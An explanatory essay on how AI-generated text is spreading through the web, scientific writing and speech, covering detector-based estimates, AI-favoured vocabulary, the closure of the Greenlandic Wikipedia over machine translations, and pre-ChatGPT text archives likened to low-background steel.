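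Similar answers are also weak evidence of recursive training, because post-training alone can make answers less varied. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, before and after post-training, and found that post-training narrowed the range of topics they raised. The models may still be able to produce some of the lost variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors to ask for something unexpected, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But people who publish the answers to plain requests will mostly add the common ones to the next crawl.

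In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 15 models produced 750 metaphors for time, of which 80.5 per cent involved a river. That could reflect a loss of variety, or the models could have learned what people say, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. To find out, one would have to ask people the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues asked a small group of paid online participants, but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

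## AI-favoured wording on the web and in human speech

The models' most popular answers can reach later models through the web only if people publish them, so it matters how much of the web AI has written. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated this for Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of the 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram, a free AI detector, scored each page from 0 for human writing to 1 for AI writing. They counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which made up 10 per cent of the July 2026 sample.

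A crawl includes pages that predate ChatGPT and so could not have been written with it. Among pages dated after its release, the share with AI text is 35 per cent. But Pew Research Center notes that only about 10 to 15 per cent of crawled pages state a publication date, and that these are not a random selection. The 35 per cent figure is consistent with the share for the whole crawl if about a quarter of all pages are newer than ChatGPT. If more are, the undated new pages must contain less AI text than the dated ones, and 35 per cent is too high for new pages as a whole.

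### Old pages as a control

The old pages also make it possible to check the detector. In the crawls of 2021 and 2022, it flagged about 1.1 per cent of pages with .com addresses. Nearly all of these are presumably human writing that the detector misjudged, although some machine-made text did exist by then. Call this rate of false alarms f. If the detector catches every AI page, then

flagged share = AI share + f × (1 − AI share)

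and therefore

AI share = (flagged share − f) / (1 − f)

In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.35 per cent of .com pages. The corrected share is (0.0935 − 0.0107) / (1 − 0.0107), or about 8.4 per cent. The same calculation works for the other kinds of address.

| Address | Flagged, 2021–22 | Flagged, early 2026 | Corrected, early 2026 | Pages in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.35% | 8.4% | 41,116 |
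| .org | 0.8% | 4.59% | 3.8% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.03% | 0.5% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.76% | 0.4% | 669 |

The gap between commercial sites and the rest is far too large to be a detector error. The figures for universities and government are less certain, since 0.76 per cent of 669 pages is only about five pages. If the detector missed a tenth of all AI pages, the .com figure would rise to about 9.3 per cent.

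The correction assumes that the detector misjudges new human writing as rarely as old human writing. Testing the detector on old pages cannot confirm this assumption, which would become false if people began to write more like chatbots.

### Why another estimate is one half

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a much higher figure. The marketing agency also sampled Common Crawl, but kept only 55,400 English pages that had a date, at least 100 words and a label in their code marking them as articles. It also required the pages to be actual articles or lists, which excluded shop pages, home pages and forum threads. The share that was mainly AI-written, averaged over three detectors, reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025.

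Most of the difference from Pew's 35 per cent probably comes from this selection, because articles are cheap to generate and can attract visitors from search engines. Timing also contributes, since Graphite reports each quarter's new articles separately, while Pew's figure combines everything dated since November 2022, including months when few people used chatbots. Graphite's definition of AI writing is stricter than Pew's, counting an article only if AI wrote most of it, so the definition does not explain Graphite's higher figure.

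Graphite suspects that the growth in AI articles stopped because they do badly in search. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* reports the agency's earlier finding that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles that appear in Google Search. Readers may therefore see much less AI text than the web contains. Crawlers collect pages whether or not anybody reads them, so the AI share of training data can keep rising even if the AI share of new articles doesn't.

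### How reliable the detectors are

Epoch AI tested three AI-text detectors on 495 passages that 99 well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4 per cent. When leading models wrote from a short, plain prompt, each detector missed at most 1 per cent of the passages. But when a model first read five passages by an author and then imitated that author's style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent. Imitations of scientific prose were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of them.

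Other detectors are much worse, especially on short texts. In one test of passages of up to ten words, a detector called Binoculars wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the human-written ones as AI-generated.

Even good detectors disagree about individual pages. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96 per cent. Because most pages are plainly human, two detectors that flagged pages at random would agree on about 90 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. If the models flag about equally many pages, these numbers imply that both flagged slightly less than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

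A detector's estimate of the overall share of AI-written pages is much more reliable than its classification of any one page, because false positives and misses partly cancel out and pages that predate AI writing tools help correct the remaining error. Anyone using a detector to collect purely human text has to rely on the less reliable classifications of individual pages.

### More alike and more cheerful

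In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of missing dates by sampling pages according to when the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web copies, first saved them. They drew 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025. By mid-2025, about 35 per cent of new websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. This matches Pew's figure for dated pages, but both teams used detectors from Pangram, so the two figures may share some errors.

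The researchers then used a text encoder, of the kind that Liu and Han used on their eight models, to measure how close pairs of texts were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.070 among AI pages and 0.053 among the rest, a difference of 33 per cent. This is evidence of variance loss, since a web with more AI pages covers a narrower range of meanings. The absolute difference is small, because both averages are close to 0 on a scale where 1 means identical.

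A second classifier rated how positive each text sounded. AI pages scored 107 per cent higher on average than the rest (0.70 against 0.34). If 35 per cent of new pages are AI text and human writers don't change their tone, the average for new pages still rises from 0.34 to about 0.47, which is directional drift.

These comparisons do not establish that AI is the cause. If companies use chatbots mainly for advertisements and buying guides, those pages would be cheerful and similar even if people had written them. A fairer test would compare AI and human pages of the same kind.

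Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web as a whole changed with its share of AI text. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar to one another (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). But the AI share rose over the whole period, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it too. Changes in which sites the Internet Archive saves could also produce these correlations. To attribute the change to AI, one would need to know how the web would have developed without it.

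They found no significant effect on variety of style or on factual accuracy, which 50 people checked by looking up claims from the pages. Yet 83 per cent of the US adults they surveyed believed that individual styles were giving way to a uniform voice.

The correlation for style was 0.24, which is weak evidence that style has not changed. With only 33 months of data, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, a range that includes the 0.47 that counted as a clear effect on meaning.

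The measure is also crude. Dolezal and colleagues listed the three-character sequences in the first 2,000 characters of each page ("delve" contains "del", "elv" and "lve") and calculated how many of them two pages shared. Most English pages share the common sequences anyway, and a sequence counts once however often it occurs.

This measure could easily miss a large change in favourite words. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that AI models favour, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their combined frequency more than doubled, from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. But a passage of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words, still contains on average only about half a word more, up from 0.4 such words to 0.9.

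The doubling is also a drift in one direction, whereas Dolezal and colleagues tested for a loss of variance. Sourati and colleagues do cite evidence of such a loss, from their own finding that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing.

Pew's figures also show how quickly a list of telltale words goes out of date. AI-favoured words had reached 25.7 per 10,000 by early 2024 and hardly rose afterwards, although the flagged share of .com pages more than doubled over the next two years. A count based on the words AI favoured in 2023 would have suggested that AI text had stopped spreading. Em dashes, by contrast, stayed near 5 per 10,000 words until 2024 and then doubled. The starting point is also uncertain, because few pages in the early 2023 crawls were newer than ChatGPT.

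### Excess words in scientific papers

Scientific abstracts are better suited to this kind of count because they have reliable dates and vary little in form from year to year. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted their method from estimates of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each word, they extended the 2021 to 2022 trend linearly to 2024 and compared that projection with the share of 2024 abstracts containing the word.

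"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts had presumably been processed by a language model. Combining many such words raised this minimum estimate to 13.5 per cent.

To check whether such jumps happen every year, the researchers repeated the analysis for each year from 2013. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, almost all of them related to the pandemic itself, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, and 379 of them were style words that would fit any subject, so a new research topic can't explain the pattern. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) supports this reading by comparing papers with AI paraphrases of the same papers. The words that AI added or removed overlapped with the words whose use had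 changed in real papers, and almost all of the overlap was general language, not technical terms.

Kobak and colleagues admit that their method cannot distinguish authors who use AI from authors who have picked up its words. They expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower.

In a follow-up, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate. Let q be the share of papers that contain a certain word and h the share that would contain it if people wrote without AI. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the share of such papers would have to be at least

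(q − h) / (1 − h)

For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 50 per cent and the old trend predicted an h of 33 per cent, which gives a minimum AI-assisted share of 25 per cent. The researchers then counted papers that contained any word from a long list. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from the list, so the minimum is close to the true share. They applied this method to almost 1.2 million biomedical papers and estimated that 89 per cent of those from December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance.

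A paper counts towards the 89 per cent if AI affected any part of it, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of the text AI wrote. In passages of equal length, the share was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods. But even limited help can change a text considerably. In an experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models given human essays to edit changed the writing throughout.

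For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37 per cent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent for the rest. Before 2023, authors in the second group used the listed words much less than those in the first, but by 2025 they used them almost as often. Many of these authors may be glad of the change, since editors and reviewers expect fluent English.

The estimate depends on h, which no one can observe because it describes what people would have written without AI. If authors had picked up the habit and now used "these" in 40 per cent of abstracts without help, the minimum for that word would fall from 25 to 17 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that extending the old trend becomes less reliable every year, because some people copy AI's words and others avoid them. They take reassurance from surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70 per cent of researchers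 said they used AI to help with writing.

The change extends beyond English and beyond science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news articles from 2020–2021 with articles from 2023–2024. On average, AI-associated words became 15.1 per cent more frequent, while comparable ordinary words became 4.5 per cent less frequent. AI-associated words increased in 26 languages and decreased in eight. These figures don't separate articles by journalists who used AI from articles by journalists who had only read AI-generated text.

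### "Delve" in conversation

Speech can separate people's own use of AI-favoured words from pasted chatbot text, because people can't easily paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. But they can read one aloud, so the best evidence comes from unscripted talk. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues first analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube. They found the same AI-favoured words, but many academics speak from a script. For a later version of the paper, they therefore analysed podcasts published up to April 2026.

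The researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges between them. They then used a classifier trained on the sound of hesitations, repetitions and corrections to remove conversations that seemed scripted, which left 824,634 episodes. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models polish texts from before its release and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

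The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT comes from a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined frequency had followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The mixture excludes close synonyms and words that ChatGPT favours or avoids. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The increase was 32 per cent in education podcasts and 31 per cent in business podcasts, while in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common.

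Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin. To rule out a trend already under way, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. Use of the favoured words did not accelerate at any of those dates.

Reading aloud is harder to rule out. The classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time, so some scripted episodes must remain. If they made up a tenth of the sample, "delve" would have to become more than five times as common in them to account for the whole rise. Increases that large do happen in writing, as the 28-fold excess of "delves" in abstracts shows.

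An experiment with 496 people provides more direct evidence that speakers adopt a chatbot's words. The participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

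Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused this difference. But the experiment was a single short session, and "mug" and "cup" are words that everyone already uses. It shows that people pick up words from a chatbot without noticing, as they do from one another, but it can't show that the habit lasts for months.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker effect. It compared equal numbers of episodes of 17 conversational podcasts from before and after 2022, 22.1 million words in all. Using the same programmes in both periods reduces the risk that a change in speakers or subjects explains the result. On a weighted average, 20 AI-associated words became about 16 per cent more common, while their synonyms barely changed. But only five of the 20 rose significantly individually, and "crucial"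 and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, from roughly 30 uses to 50, which is too few to exclude chance. The study leaves open whether AI exposure or ordinary language change caused the overall rise.

In Yakura and colleagues' data, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15 per cent below the comparison in science and technology podcasts. OpenAI's newer models used the word less, and speakers may have begun to avoid it after the press made it famous as a sign of AI writing. Jedlička expects this kind of resistance. It seems to have worked for "delve", which people had learned to recognise, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected level.

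These findings are evidence of directional drift in human speech, but they provide little evidence about variance loss. A word can become more common without displacing any other, and Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) similarly treats the findings as support for the idea that people adopt AI's preferences, but argues that showing a loss of diversity would require separate evidence that people choose among fewer alternatives.

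### Pizza, Christmas and Indian writers

The direction in which AI suggestions push writers matters more when the suggestions concern customs as well as vocabulary. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants in each country, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

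The model's most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to be American. It adapted when a writer had already mentioned something Indian. AI supplied 53 per cent of the characters in the Indian participants' texts, compared with 42 per cent in the Americans'. The Indian participants also corrected its suggestions in more of their texts and gained less speed from each one they accepted than the Americans did.

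With AI suggestions, the Indians' texts became more like the Americans'. The change went beyond the choice of food, as some participants described their own dishes and festivals as if explaining them to a Western visitor. This is directional drift, because the texts converged toward the American style rather than a midpoint between the two. It is also variance loss across the whole set of texts, because a difference between the groups shrank.

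About half of the text came from GPT-4o, so the result mainly concerns what people accept from a machine. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the participants wrote differently once the suggestions stopped. This hardly matters for training data, because a crawler would collect the texts as the work of Indian writers either way. A later model could then learn that Indians describe Diwali this way.

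### When people sound like the detector's idea of AI

Yakura and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor that keeps models from drifting. The effect is concentrated in a few dozen of the 3,535 words they studied, and the average change across the whole vocabulary was close to zero. This year's podcasts can still show how often people say "bicycle", for example. But the experiment suggests that people can pick up almost any word a chatbot keeps using, and nobody has a full list of the words models favour.

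Detectors don't solve this problem, since even a perfect one would label a person's unaided writing as human when it was in a chatbot's style. Real detectors may wrongly flag some of this writing as AI-generated, and the accuracy tests would not reveal those errors. Epoch AI and Graphite both measured false alarms on text from before ChatGPT, because it was the only text they could be confident people had written. It is therefore unknown how often detectors misjudge human writing from 2026.

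Such mistakes would also hide part of the cultural change. Suppose people write 1,000 office emails without any help, and 200 of them have taken on a chatbot's warm tone. A detector wrongly flags half of those 200 as AI-written and passes the rest of the emails. A researcher who discards the flagged emails to get a clean human sample is left with 900, of which 100 are warm, and would report a share of about 11 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

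## Greenlandic Wikipedia and other small-language sources

Most estimates of how much web text is written by AI concern English, where a vast amount of human writing dilutes the AI text. Smaller languages have far less human writing to dilute it. The best-known case is the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which people who did not speak Greenlandic filled with machine translations. A Wikimedia committee decided in September 2025 to close it.

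### An encyclopedia with almost no Greenlandic authors

Kalaallisut, the standard form of Greenlandic, has roughly 60,000 speakers. People of all ages speak it every day, but hardly any speakers wrote for the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee who signs as MF-W counts only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades. Anyone may edit any edition of Wikipedia, so outsiders could add articles in a language they couldn't read.

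Kenneth Wehr, the administrator who tried to rescue Greenlandic Wikipedia, knows Greenlandic. He found that many pages looked plausible to an outsider but were wrong or unreadable, with grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. MIT Technology Review reported his findings in 2025, and Eurac Research's *Greenland*, by the minority-rights researcher Mattia Zeba, summarises that report.

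The way Greenlandic builds words makes such errors easy to make and hard for an outsider to notice. A single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. *Palasi* means "priest", *palasinngorpoq* means "he becomes a priest", and *palasinngortippaa* means "he causes him to become a priest". The sounds also often change where the parts of a word meet. Many correct words are therefore rare or absent in any small collection of text, and a translation system has to assemble them from parts. The result may look Greenlandic to someone who doesn't speak the language, but they can't tell whether the parts belong together.

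MF-W announced on 12 September 2025 that the committee had accepted the proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. The reasons were the risk of harm to the language, an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland, and the lack of any real community of users. The only active administrator had to keep finding and deleting machine-made text. But the site had hardly grown in five years, and an encyclopedia with one or two native contributors would have struggled even without AI.

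The committee wanted the remaining content moved to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial versions of new language editions, so that Greenlandic speakers could use it later. Developers could still train on the faulty articles after the site's closure, because public web archives may hold copies from earlier years.

### Four links, one of them well documented

The usual account of the loop runs as follows:

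1. The language has little text online, and Wikipedia is a large part of it.
2. People who don't speak the language fill Wikipedia with machine translations.
3. Developers train new translation systems on those articles.
4. The new systems repeat the errors, and people publish them as new articles.

Wikipedia's machine translations are well documented, but its importance as a source is less certain, at least for Greenlandic. According to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024), the law requires all government texts to appear in both Danish and Greenlandic. The newspaper Sermitsiaq has published its articles in both languages since 1958, and its digital archive alone contains 23,000 of them. A developer with access to this material would have much more Greenlandic text than Wikipedia offered.

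The claim that someone trained a translation system on the faulty articles is an inference, though a reasonable one, since developers crawl the web and Wikipedia is free to copy. Eurac Research first writes that the text "may" end up in training data, then describes the whole loop as fact without naming a system that learned from the articles. In a 2023 article, the Greenlandic media researcher Signe Ravn-Højgaard pointed out that outsiders do not know what these systems were trained on.

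Nobody appears to have traced an error from a machine translator into Greenlandic Wikipedia and back into a translator. MF-W blames experimental Greenlandic translators for the earlier nonsense and tools such as Google Translate for the more recent. Some early systems could add errors to the web but could not learn them from it, because they followed rules that linguists wrote by hand. Bick describes a translator of this kind in *A Modular Machine Translation Pipeline for Greenlandic*. The Danish company MediaCatch stated in *New Greenlandic-Danish Translation Tool Revolutionizes Communication Between Denmark and Greenland* (2024) that Google did not yet offer Greenlandic in January 2024. Google Translate can therefore account only for articles from roughly the last 20 months before the decision.

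Bad output doesn't prove that the training data contained bad articles, because a system that has seen too little Greenlandic will also write it badly. Even human text can cause errors if it is badly prepared. Greenland's language secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, runs a translator called Nutserut, which relies on Danish texts paired with Greenlandic versions. In *AI oversættelsespraksis* (Lorentzen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Greenland, an employee said that Nutserut produces strange translations because nobody had yet checked whether the pairs match.

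Better evidence of the loop would resemble the Jones Foods case, in which an invented company name from one dataset turned up in a later Claude model. When Lorentzen had ChatGPT translate instructions for joining a co-operative shop, it made up the word *bonneq* for the Danish *bon* ("receipt"), which the human translator had rendered as *pisinermut uppernarsaat*. If a made-up word like this had first appeared in a Wikipedia article and several new translators then began to use it, that would be strong evidence of the loop.

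Machine translation from Greenlandic has meanwhile improved. In Ellekrog (2024), *As AI makes Arctic languages accessible, fears of disinformation rise*, Ravn-Højgaard says that models such as ChatGPT had suddenly become able to translate Greenlandic texts well. A translator at the national broadcaster KNR told Lorentzen much the same about translation into Danish, but said that the word order was always a mess in translations into Greenlandic. Better Danish translations are therefore weak evidence that the loop is harmless, because the loop runs on text that machines write in Greenlandic.

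### Two thousand faulty articles

If people added 2,000 faulty articles to the English Wikipedia, which has about seven million articles, the faulty ones would make up about 0.03 per cent of it. In a language whose Wikipedia had 1,000 good articles, the same 2,000 would make up two thirds.

The effect on a single word can be even larger. If one good article in a hundred contains the correct word for "receipt" and 40 faulty articles contain an invented one, the small language has 10 articles with the correct word and 40 with the wrong one. A model that reproduces these proportions exactly will write the wrong word four times out of five. In English, there would be 70,000 articles with the correct word and the same 40 with a wrong one.

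Writing more good articles is a slow way to repair this. People would have to write 37,000 of them to cut the faulty share from 67 to 5 per cent, while deleting all but 52 of the faulty ones would have the same effect. Deletion is easier, but somebody who knows the language has to read all 3,000 pages first, which takes ten months at ten pages a day. In that time, others can add new machine translations in minutes.

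Adding other human text helps much more. If a developer trains on the 23,000 articles from the newspaper Sermitsiaq as well as the encyclopedia, the faulty share falls to about 8 per cent, or less if the newspaper articles are longer. But Sermitsiaq has commercial reasons to keep control of its archive. MultiLingual's *Not Just a Tool—A Strategy* praises the paper for using the archive itself instead of handing it to companies like Google. Developers working on Inuktitut, a related language in Canada, also want their communities to control language technology, partly to defend against malicious uses of AI, as Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*.

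Communities have good reasons to withhold their best text, but if they do so while outsiders' nonsense is free to copy, the large companies' models may learn from text that is worse than the language's writing as a whole. It is unclear how much this matters for Greenlandic, since part of the newspaper is on the open web and crawlers may have copied it already.

### Who would notice

English Wikipedia has many thousands of editors, so someone will probably object to a strange article. The Greenlandic edition depended on one person. Upper secondary schools in Greenland also teach mainly in Danish, so a student who finds a bad Greenlandic page can read the Danish edition instead of correcting it.

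AI detectors are little help with Greenlandic. Pew Research Center and Graphite counted only English pages, and a detector for Greenlandic would need its own tests on writing known to be human. English detectors are also a poor model, because they mostly look for the habits of fluent chatbots, and the problem on the Greenlandic Wikipedia was text that no competent speaker would have written.

Oqaasileriffik offers dictionaries, a spellchecker and a program that breaks words into their parts. These are more useful here than a detector because they can flag a word that doesn't exist, whether a person or a machine wrote it. They can't catch a sentence that uses real words but means the wrong thing. In the shop instructions, for example, ChatGPT also wrote *tigusisimasoq toqqorteriuk*, which uses real words but by Lorentzen's account means something like "put away the one who has taken something".

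The supply of new human text is also fragile when it depends on a few people. Larsen (2026) reports in *Grønlands bogbranche møder udfordringer* that Lene Therkildsen, after more than 20 years at the Greenlandic publisher Milik, no longer accepts new manuscripts and is open to someone else taking over. She is also asking for better conditions for the book trade. AI is not the stated cause. One small publisher's decision would have little effect in a large language, but it may affect how many books appear in Greenland.

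### A translator trained on a newspaper

The same newspaper archive provides the best case for AI in Greenlandic. MediaCatch used it to train a translator, Nutserisoq, which it released with Sermitsiaq in January 2024. Sermitsiaq's editor-in-chief, Masaana Egede, had been sceptical because experts had long said that a computer could never learn the language. He told Polar Journal that the first version was quite bad, but that the quality of the third astonished him.

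Sermitsiaq's journalists usually write in Danish. Its translators used to translate every article word for word, but now they correct a draft from the translation tool Nutserisoq. According to MultiLingual, this has cut the work on an article from hours to minutes. All four translators still had their jobs in May 2024. Other businesses get access to the tool by subscribing to the paper, whose digital subscriptions have more than doubled since the tool arrived.

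Most of this comes from people with an interest in the tool's success. Lorentzen's interviews with employees of four organisations in Nuuk provide a small independent check. The Air Greenland employee uses Nutserisoq to translate short internal news items into Greenlandic, but always finds something to correct. The interviewee at the government's translation office, where mistakes could affect political decisions, does not use AI translation at all.

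Lorentzen also compared machine translations with professional ones. Nutserisoq conveyed the content of a government text fairly well, but it followed the Danish word order and left the abbreviation TAC (total allowable catch) unexplained, while the human translator put it into Greenlandic. It did much worse on Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen*, as one would expect of a system trained on news. For example, the heading *Anden historie* means "Second story", but Nutserisoq translated *anden* in its other sense, "another". Lorentzen examined only three texts, and newer models may do better.

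Nutserisoq has probably increased the amount of competent writing in Greenlandic, because it makes such writing easier to produce and people who know the language check the result. But nobody seems to have measured the increase. If Air Greenland's staff would have translated the same news items anyway, the tool has saved them time without adding any Greenlandic text.

Even good machine drafts can change the language. If a busy editor corrects wrong words but leaves the Danish word order, each article is readable, but Greenlandic as a whole moves a little towards Danish. Lorentzen raises a related doubt, since the Air Greenland employee who corrects the drafts is not a trained translator. A researcher could measure such a shift by comparing today's articles with those written before Nutserisoq was introduced. But many of the older articles are also translations from Danish, so they can't show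 how people write when they start in Greenlandic.

### More of the language, or more of one variety

Kalaallisut, the standard form of Greenlandic, is based on the dialect of the west coast. People in the east speak Tunumiisut and those in the far north speak Inuktun, and speakers of the three have trouble understanding one another. According to Eurac Research, only Kalaallisut gets institutional support, which has caused resentment in the east. A tool that makes it faster to write Kalaallisut may strengthen Greenlandic against Danish but also widen the gap between Kalaallisut and the other two, which a count of Greenlandic text would not show.

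Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, examines this problem for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, and describes two ways AI could weaken such a language. If chatbots handle it badly, people who would gladly have used it switch to the dominant language, and less new human text appears in it. If chatbots handle it smoothly but in one standardised form, that form may spread through teaching materials and public texts into later training data, displacing dialect words, forms of politeness and ways of telling a story.

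AI could also make a minority language usable for tasks that now require the dominant one, and people might write more in it without much loss of variety. Chang does not predict which will happen. The paper sets out eight propositions for others to test and treats the effect on communities as an open question, because existing experiments show that models lose variety when they train on their own output but do not show that speakers change how they use their language.

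One of the propositions would be fairly easy to test. Among people able and willing to use a minority language, worse AI performance in that language should lead to more switching to another language, after allowing for fluency and task difficulty. Researchers could give Hakka speakers the same task with a good or a poor assistant and record which language they finish it in.

Chang also argues that success should be measured by who takes part, what people can now do in the language, and which varieties remain available, rather than by the amount of machine-generated text. The Greenlandic Wikipedia would have failed on all three measures even if its articles had been correct, because almost no Greenlanders took part in writing it.

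## Low-background steel, wordfreq and the archives of pre-2022 text

The simplest human baseline is text from before chatbots, such as the articles that Sermitsiaq's translators wrote without a machine draft. People who collect old text for this purpose often compare it to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions. They usually don't mention that physicists can now buy clean new steel.

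### How steel became radioactive

A whole-body counter measures tiny amounts of radioactive material inside a person, such as a worker at a nuclear site. Natural background radiation would swamp the signal, so the detector sits in a room with thick metal walls. The walls are much less useful if the metal is itself radioactive.

Iron is not naturally radioactive. The usual contaminant in steel is cobalt-60, which forms when ordinary cobalt absorbs a neutron. Nuclear tests released it into the atmosphere, and it entered steel through the large volumes of air used in steelmaking. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013), it stays in the metal because cobalt melts at about the same temperature as iron and bonds in a similar way, so it mixes with the molten iron. Radium ends up in the slag and caesium-137 in the dust.

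Steel made before 1945 was not contaminated by nuclear fallout during production. Lynch (2007), in *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements*, describes the reuse of steel from the battleship USS Indiana, which was launched in 1941 and sold for scrap in 1962. About 210 tons of its hull was used to build a room at the University of Utah with walls, floor and ceiling 30 centimetres thick. In 1988 the room was moved to Richland, Washington, where technicians used it to measure radioactivity in the bodies of workers from the Hanford nuclear site. Background radiation inside the room is a fiftieth of the level outside over much of the energy range they measure.

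A better-known story is that low-background steel came from the German fleet that sank at Scapa Flow in 1919. A columnist in Connect Savannah thinks the story is probably exaggerated, because salvagers raised most of the ships in the 1920s and 1930s, when nobody needed such steel.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years, so after t years the remaining share is

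(1/2)^(t/5.3)

About one part in 3,800 of the cobalt-60 that existed in 1963 is left in 2026. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after that, but even cobalt-60 from 1980 is down to about one part in 400.

By 2013, Sandia National Laboratories no longer counted fallout as a significant source of radioactive contamination in steel. Most cobalt-60 in steel came from scrap, because lost medical and industrial radiation sources sometimes end up in scrapyards. In 1983, one of these contaminated more than 100 tons of metal at Auburn Steel in New York State and closed the plant for 28 days. Blast furnace operators also put cobalt-60 pellets in the furnace walls to monitor wear, and the pellets fell into the iron as the bricks eroded. Recycling then spread traces of cobalt-60 through most of the world's steel.

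Physicists who need clean steel can therefore use new steel made without scrap instead of looking for old ships. *The Detector System of The Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Experiment* (2015) describes 260 tons of stainless steel that a Chinese steelworks made to order in a single batch, with less than a fifteenth of the cobalt-60 that the experiment could tolerate. *Low Background Stainless Steel for the Pressure Vessel* (2016) explains that the builders of the PandaX-II dark-matter detector tested the iron and nickel before smelting and checked the crucible's log to make sure nobody had melted cobalt in it.

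Some of the steel came from ordinary suppliers. The best sample in *Material screening and selection for XENON100* (2011) had about one cobalt-60 decay per kilogram every 12 minutes. *The SABRE South Technical Design Report Executive Summary* (2024) describes high-purity steel made mostly from new metal as easy to obtain in Australia. Old metal is still useful, though, and *The Dortmund Low Background Facility* (2015) lists early twentieth-century steel and 2,000-year-old Roman lead among the least contaminated materials.

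### A catalogue of old text

People online began comparing text to low-background steel within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The best-known person to use the comparison is John Graham-Cumming, a software engineer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare. Palmer's *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data* describes Graham-Cumming's project, lowbackgroundsteel.ai, as a catalogue of human-made content from before generative AI flooded the web.

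The catalogue includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. It also lists Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, most of them old enough to be out of copyright, and the Arctic Code Vault, GitHub's February 2020 snapshot of public software code, stored on film in a disused mine on Svalbard.

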